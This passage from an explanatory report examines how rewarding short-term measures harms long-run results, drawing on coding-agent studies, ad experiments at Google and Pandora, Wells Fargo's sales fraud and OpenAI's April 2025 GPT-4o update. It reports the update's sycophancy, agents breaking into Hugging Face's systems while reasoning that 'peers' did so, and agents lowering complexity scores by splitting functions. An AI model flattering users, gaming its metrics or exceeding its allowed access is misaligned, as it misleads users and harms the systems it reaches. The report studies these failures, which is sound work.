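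The people running each project also had to accept the code that contained these faults. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged 10 percentage points more of their pull requests without review, later commits replaced agents' lines about 6% faster relative to people's. This suggests that review helps, but the study can't separate harm caused by the agent from harm caused by careless acceptance. Teams that skip review may also write vaguer requests or give agents riskier work. The six project characteristics they tested, including the rate of unreviewed merges, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

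The same difficulty applies to the estimates for Cursor and for autonomous agents, which combine the effect of the tool with the effects of everything people did differently after adopting it. If an agent doubles the number of pull requests and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets half the attention. Code quality could then fall even if the agent wrote as well as the people it replaced. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys people who work in the industry. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises its finding that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability when their foundations are weak.

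### How the measurement can decide the result

Other studies of merged code reach different conclusions about how long agents' code lasts. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested whether the disagreement comes from the code or from how researchers measure it. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They did this in 88 ways, varying nine choices about method, such as whether moving a line counts as changing it and whether to compare code across all projects or only within each one.

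Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to remain unchanged for longer than people's code. Analytical choices affected the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works autonomously, the conclusion depended on these choices. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than people's when they treated every line as independent evidence. Only 3 of 22 did so when they allowed for similarities between lines from the same project, which is no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random. Within projects, no analysis found a difference.

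The second treatment is more credible. If the shop's owners abandon their gift-voucher system and delete 5,000 lines that an agent wrote, they have made one decision, possibly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. An analysis that counts the deletion as 5,000 independent failures will greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

Rahman and colleagues also re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data. They too found no clear overall difference between agents' and people's code within projects. But whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how the researchers sorted commits by purpose. Keyword rules, which might label any commit containing the word "fix" as a correction, agreed poorly with human judgments, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people.

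Xia and Miller sorted most commits with rules and the unclear ones with a language model. When one of them labelled 100 commits by hand, the agreement was 0.94, so their sorting may have been better than the keyword rules in the later study. Still, the 49% figure is tentative. Their security finding does not depend on sorting commits. An automatic scanner found 1.51 times as many serious weaknesses per line in the agents' source code as in people's.

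Even a perfect measurement of survival would be hard to interpret. The shop's owners may leave code alone because it works well, nobody uses it, or nobody dares to touch it. The agent's March discount, for example, would survive untouched until June.

### Projects with written instructions for their agents

Averages across projects also hide differences in how teams use agents. Some teams keep a file of instructions in the project for every agent that works there, such as to use named constants instead of unexplained numbers or to run a style checker before finishing. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalyzed the projects in the study of autonomous agents, separating those with such files from those without. Their category also includes settings and design documents, but written rules were by far the most common kind in their separate sample of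 company projects.

The clearest comparison is among projects that had not used an AI editor before.

| Average change after adopting an agent | No AI instructions or settings in the project | AI instructions or settings in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated code | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in those without, although the projects with instructions added more code. This would be expected if part of the problem is that the agent never receives the global objective. In every task, a project file supplies conventions that the request and the tests leave out, as a style guide does. It also keeps a standing rule close to the work, which sharply reduced violations in the GHOST experiments. A file is less useful for a limit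 on a total. For example, an instruction to keep the checkout page's loading time under two seconds does little unless the agent can measure the current loading time.

However, the teams chose whether to write instructions, and that choice could produce the same pattern. A team that writes down its coding standards may also review more strictly, test more and pay for better models. Projects with instructions had a median of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 stars and 87 pull requests for the others. Difference-in-differences removes any constant advantage of the more careful teams, but it cannot adjust for their coping better with an agent once they adopt it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues name engineering discipline and model quality as possible explanations, and present the result as a hypothesis.

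The timing of the instruction files further weakens the case for them. The researchers classified each project by the files it contained in November 2025, at the end of the study. Among the projects with instructions in this comparison, only 3.8% had them before the month they adopted an agent. The rest added the files in that month or later, so the instructions cannot have shaped all of the agent's work. Some teams may have written rules because their code was already deteriorating, which would make projects with instructions look worse and hide part of any benefit.

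The gap could also be partly chance. If the two complexity estimates were independent, they would differ by about 1.3 standard errors, less than researchers normally require to treat a difference as real. This check is rough because the two groups share controls.

The controlled test in SlopCodeBench gives some independent support, since advice on clean code lowered erosion there, though it hardly slowed the decline that followed. In the field study, by contrast, the gap between projects with and without instructions widened over the six months after adoption. Teams may have added their rules during that period, or they may have been reviewing and tidying the agents' work in ways no file records. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call for studies that fix the instructions before a project adopts an agent. If researchers also assigned the instructions to projects at random, they could separate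 the effect of the text from that of the team's habits.

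## Companies and online services that rewarded short-term measures

Online services routinely test a change with an *A/B test*, in which they show the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then compare the two groups. A few services have kept the groups in place long enough to compare early results with late ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The platforms care about results over quarters and years, but they usually judge each change by its early effect, much as a per-task grader judges an agent by its result on each task.

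### More ads on Google's search page

A short test can favour a harmful change if the benefit is immediate and the harm builds up slowly. Suppose a search engine puts more ads on its results page, and revenue rises 5% at once. Over the following months, people learn that the extra ads are rarely useful, and they click less on all ads. Let the fall in their willingness to click after t days be

8% × (1 − e^(−t/60))

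| Days since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Revenue compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +5.0% |
| 14 | 1.7% | +3.3% |
| 54 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 365 | 8.0% | −3.4% |

A two-week test would approve this change, which starts to lose money in the eighth week.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain from their work at Google that running the test for longer is not enough to measure such learning. The immediate effect of a change is often much larger than the learned effect, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system. They therefore showed both groups the same page after the test, so that any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had experienced earlier. This method gave no result until the test ended, which could take months.

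To follow the learning as it happened, they added another group that also received the new page. The system redrew this group every day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the old page. Each day, the daily group and the long-term group saw the same page and differed only in their earlier experience. SWE-Maintain isolates the effect of inherited code in a similar way.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Each time, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following the curve above. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute these shifts to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked. Short-term revenue leaves out this effect of one search on later ones, just as the shop agent's March reward leaves out the extra work in June.

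Google changed what it optimised in response to the findings. The researchers built a model that predicts the learned effect from ad quality, which a short test can measure, and used it to judge new changes. In 2011 Google changed its ad ranking to put more weight on user satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

How much Google gained is unclear. In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, Gwern quotes the researchers' estimate that the cuts to mobile ads would raise long-term revenue, but points out that they did not publish how the cuts affected the number of people who stopped using the service. The model is also based on few observations, since each required a study of about three months.

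### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

Pandora, an internet radio service, directly measured how the early effects of audio ads differed from the later ones. Between June 2014 and April 2016, it played different numbers of ads to nearly 35 million listeners and kept each listener at the same level throughout. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, covered every combination of three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Another 10% of listeners formed a control group with the usual four breaks and 1.5 ads.

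People heard fewer ads than the plan allowed. Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, and the experiment covered only its mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening.

| Group | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened in final month (control = 100) | Days active in final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaks, one ad each | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
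| Six breaks, two ads each | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

Across all groups, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1% (95% interval 1.9 to 2.3). Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether, not from shorter sessions.

The effect took more than a year to develop fully. At the start, a 1% increase in ads lowered listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the drop was 0.07%. Suppose Pandora had been willing to lose 0.5% of its listening in return for 10% more ads. An early test would have shown a loss of 0.2%, which is within that limit, but the eventual loss would have been 0.7%.

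Still, the early result had the right sign, and the extra ads may have been profitable. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so it heard roughly 34% more ads in total. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by 0.14 percentage points and lowered the share who listened at all in the final month by 0.34 points. The experiment shows how much a short test understates the loss of listeners. It does not show whether that loss outweighed the revenue, because the researchers' agreement with Pandora ruled out a full analysis of costs and benefits.

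*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. As before, the effect on listening took over a year to stabilize, but the effect on subscriptions stabilized in less than six months. So how long a test should run depends on the outcome being measured as well as the change being tested.

Pandora's data also suggest caution about field studies without random assignment, such as those of coding agents. Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads by comparing the same control-group listeners at two points in time, a method closely related to difference-in-differences. This overstated the effect on listening time by a factor of about three. They suspect the cause was the limits on how often one person hears the same ad. Heavy listeners ran out of ads, so more listening led to fewer ads per hour, in addition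 to fewer ads leading to more listening.

### Estimating the long run from early measures

Few companies can run a 21-month experiment for every change. A cheaper option is a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-run result from early measures. For example, the shop's owners could use past data to estimate how visits and purchases in a customer's first two weeks relate to purchases over a year. They would then run a two-week test, calculate the predicted purchases for each customer, and compare the averages:

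estimated long-run effect = average index with the change − average index without it

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this method. Customers must receive the change at random, or effectively so. Once the owners know a customer's early behaviour and background, also knowing whether that customer received the change must not improve their prediction of the year's purchases. The relationship between early and late behaviour must be the same in the test as in the past data.

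If these assumptions fail, the index can get the direction of the long-term effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that appeals to loyal users and puts off those who are close to leaving. Suppose 80 loyal customers of a shop each spend an extra hour there, and 20 wavering customers each spend an hour less. Average time rises by 0.6 hours, but the shop loses customers if some of the 20 then leave and the 80 would have stayed anyway.

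Such reversals seem to be uncommon. At a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues drew on, 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. The exceptions tended to involve pricing, aggressive charging in games, and the quality of content. When Facebook ranked posts for some users with fewer safeguards against low-quality content such as clickbait, most measures of those users' activity were higher after a month, but their overall activity was lower after two years. The experts also warned that public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop changes that look bad early, so little is known about how those changes would have turned out.

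Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the surrogate index at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. For 1,098 test groups, they compared predictions from 14 days of data with measured results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the agreement was on the roughly 79% of 63-day results that showed no clear effect.

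The index approved 65% of the changes that passed on their 63-day results. Of the changes it approved, 79% also passed at 63 days, and none was clearly harmful. But two months is short compared with Pandora's time frame, and the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average that the index was meant to predict.

An index also becomes less reliable once people start to optimise it. One expert at the workshop described a platform where activity at 7 days had predicted activity at 60 days. If the platform sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity at 7 days rises but no longer indicates lasting interest. Training an agent on a predicted long-run value carries the same risk, as does training it on complexity scores, which agents can lower by splitting functions. The experts concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company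 uses it only to check its index.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Staff at Wells Fargo raised sales figures, a short-term measure, by breaking the law. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank increased its focus on sales volume from 1998 and relied on selling additional products to existing customers, which it called "the foundation of our business model". The Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank covers 2002 to 2016 in its Community Bank, which served individuals and small businesses. Staff there provided products under false pretences or without customers' consent, often by creating false records and misusing customers' identities. According to Bloomberg News' summary of the findings, *Wells Fargo pays US$3B, avoids prosecution for sales abuses* (2020), aggressive sales targets led thousands of employees to open millions of bogus accounts.

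An unauthorised account counted towards an employee's target just as a genuine one did, and it also improved the branch's figures. Suppose a branch has 1,000 customers with 3,000 products between them. If staff open 600 accounts that nobody asked for, the average rises from 3.0 to 3.6 products per customer, and a manager who compares branches by that average will rank this one above an honest branch that still averages 3.0.

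The law firm Constantine Cannon (2020) notes that Wells Fargo admitted collecting millions of dollars in fees and interest that it was not owed, and harming customers' credit ratings. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices, after several earlier settlements over the same practices. By then it had also replaced its chief executive and most of its independent directors.

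The case is a clear example of what Kerr called rewarding A while hoping for B. OFIA (2022), the office that hears enforcement cases brought by US bank regulators, identifies sales goals and pressure as the root cause. That supports the claim that incentives drove the misconduct, although there was no comparable bank without sales targets to measure the effect against. The employees falsified the measure itself, which differs from the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, where workers neglect what the employer cannot measure.

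The concealment was simpler than in the shop, because each unauthorised account was a violation on its own and a telephone call to the customer could have exposed it. The sales count did not record whether the customer had consented, so better grading of individual sales would have helped. According to OFIA, the division's senior leaders knew that the misconduct was widespread, and they concealed material facts about it.

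### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI also had trouble with a short-term measure when it trained an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

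OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update may therefore have failed in the same way as the shop's two changes to order numbers, each of which was harmless without the other. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings, which could confirm the cause.

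Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

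OpenAI then decided to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so its long-run effect on users is unknown. We therefore can't tell from this episode how far ratings diverge from long-run benefit, the kind of gap Pandora's experiment could measure for ads. Later research gives some indication. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their well-being did not improve, and in which sycophantic models made users more dependent and less inclined to help others.

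Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being, using outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. They acknowledge that these outcomes are delayed and hard to turn into a training signal, so developers would probably need early measures that predict them. This carries the same risk that training will improve the early measures without improving the outcomes. Some users also want the agreeable version, and complained when a later model seemed cold.

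### Simpler measures or broader ones

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) that AI companies train models to score highly on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and task completion, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while pursuing a task, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

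Acemoglu suspects that training a whole model for each new score also distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can be sure because the models are so complex. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

A simpler measure may omit more of what people want. OpenAI argued for "better and more comprehensive reward signals" in its account of the GPT-4o update, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, unlimited optimisation drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Simple measures can also be gamed, as Wells Fargo's count of products sold was.

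On the other hand, the reward OpenAI added apparently made its model worse by weakening the effect of a better reward. The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop also preferred simple indices, because decision-makers need to understand why an index has changed. The number of measures probably matters less than whether anyone has checked them against a long-run result, as Google did with the quality of its ads.

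A separate proposal is to confine a model to one domain. An agent without access to outside systems cannot break into them, and people can more easily list what matters in a narrow domain. But a narrow domain can still have limits on totals, such as the total loading time of the shop's checkout page.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Online services, companies and model training all select by a measured score. An online service keeps the product changes that raise a short-term measure, a company with a sales target favours employees who sell more by whatever means, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Such selection can produce a bad result even if nobody wants it. In this respect, product changes are a better comparison for training than bank employees are, because product changes have no motives.

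Wells Fargo's targets made cheating worthwhile for employees who already wanted to keep their jobs or earn more, whereas training can shape a model's own tendencies. People who falsify records also generally know they are breaking a rule. An agent may recognize this too, as the one that attacked Hugging Face did, or it may overlook the rule, as agents did in the GHOST tests.

Fear of dismissal or prosecution can deter a person from a violation they have never tried, but a penalty in training changes a model only when the model commits the violation during training and the grader detects it. An employee can also object to a target, resign or report it to a regulator.

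Wells Fargo's misconduct involved thousands of people and lasted 14 years. A model update can bring the same habit to every user at once, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. But restoring the earlier model took only about 24 hours once OpenAI had decided to do it.
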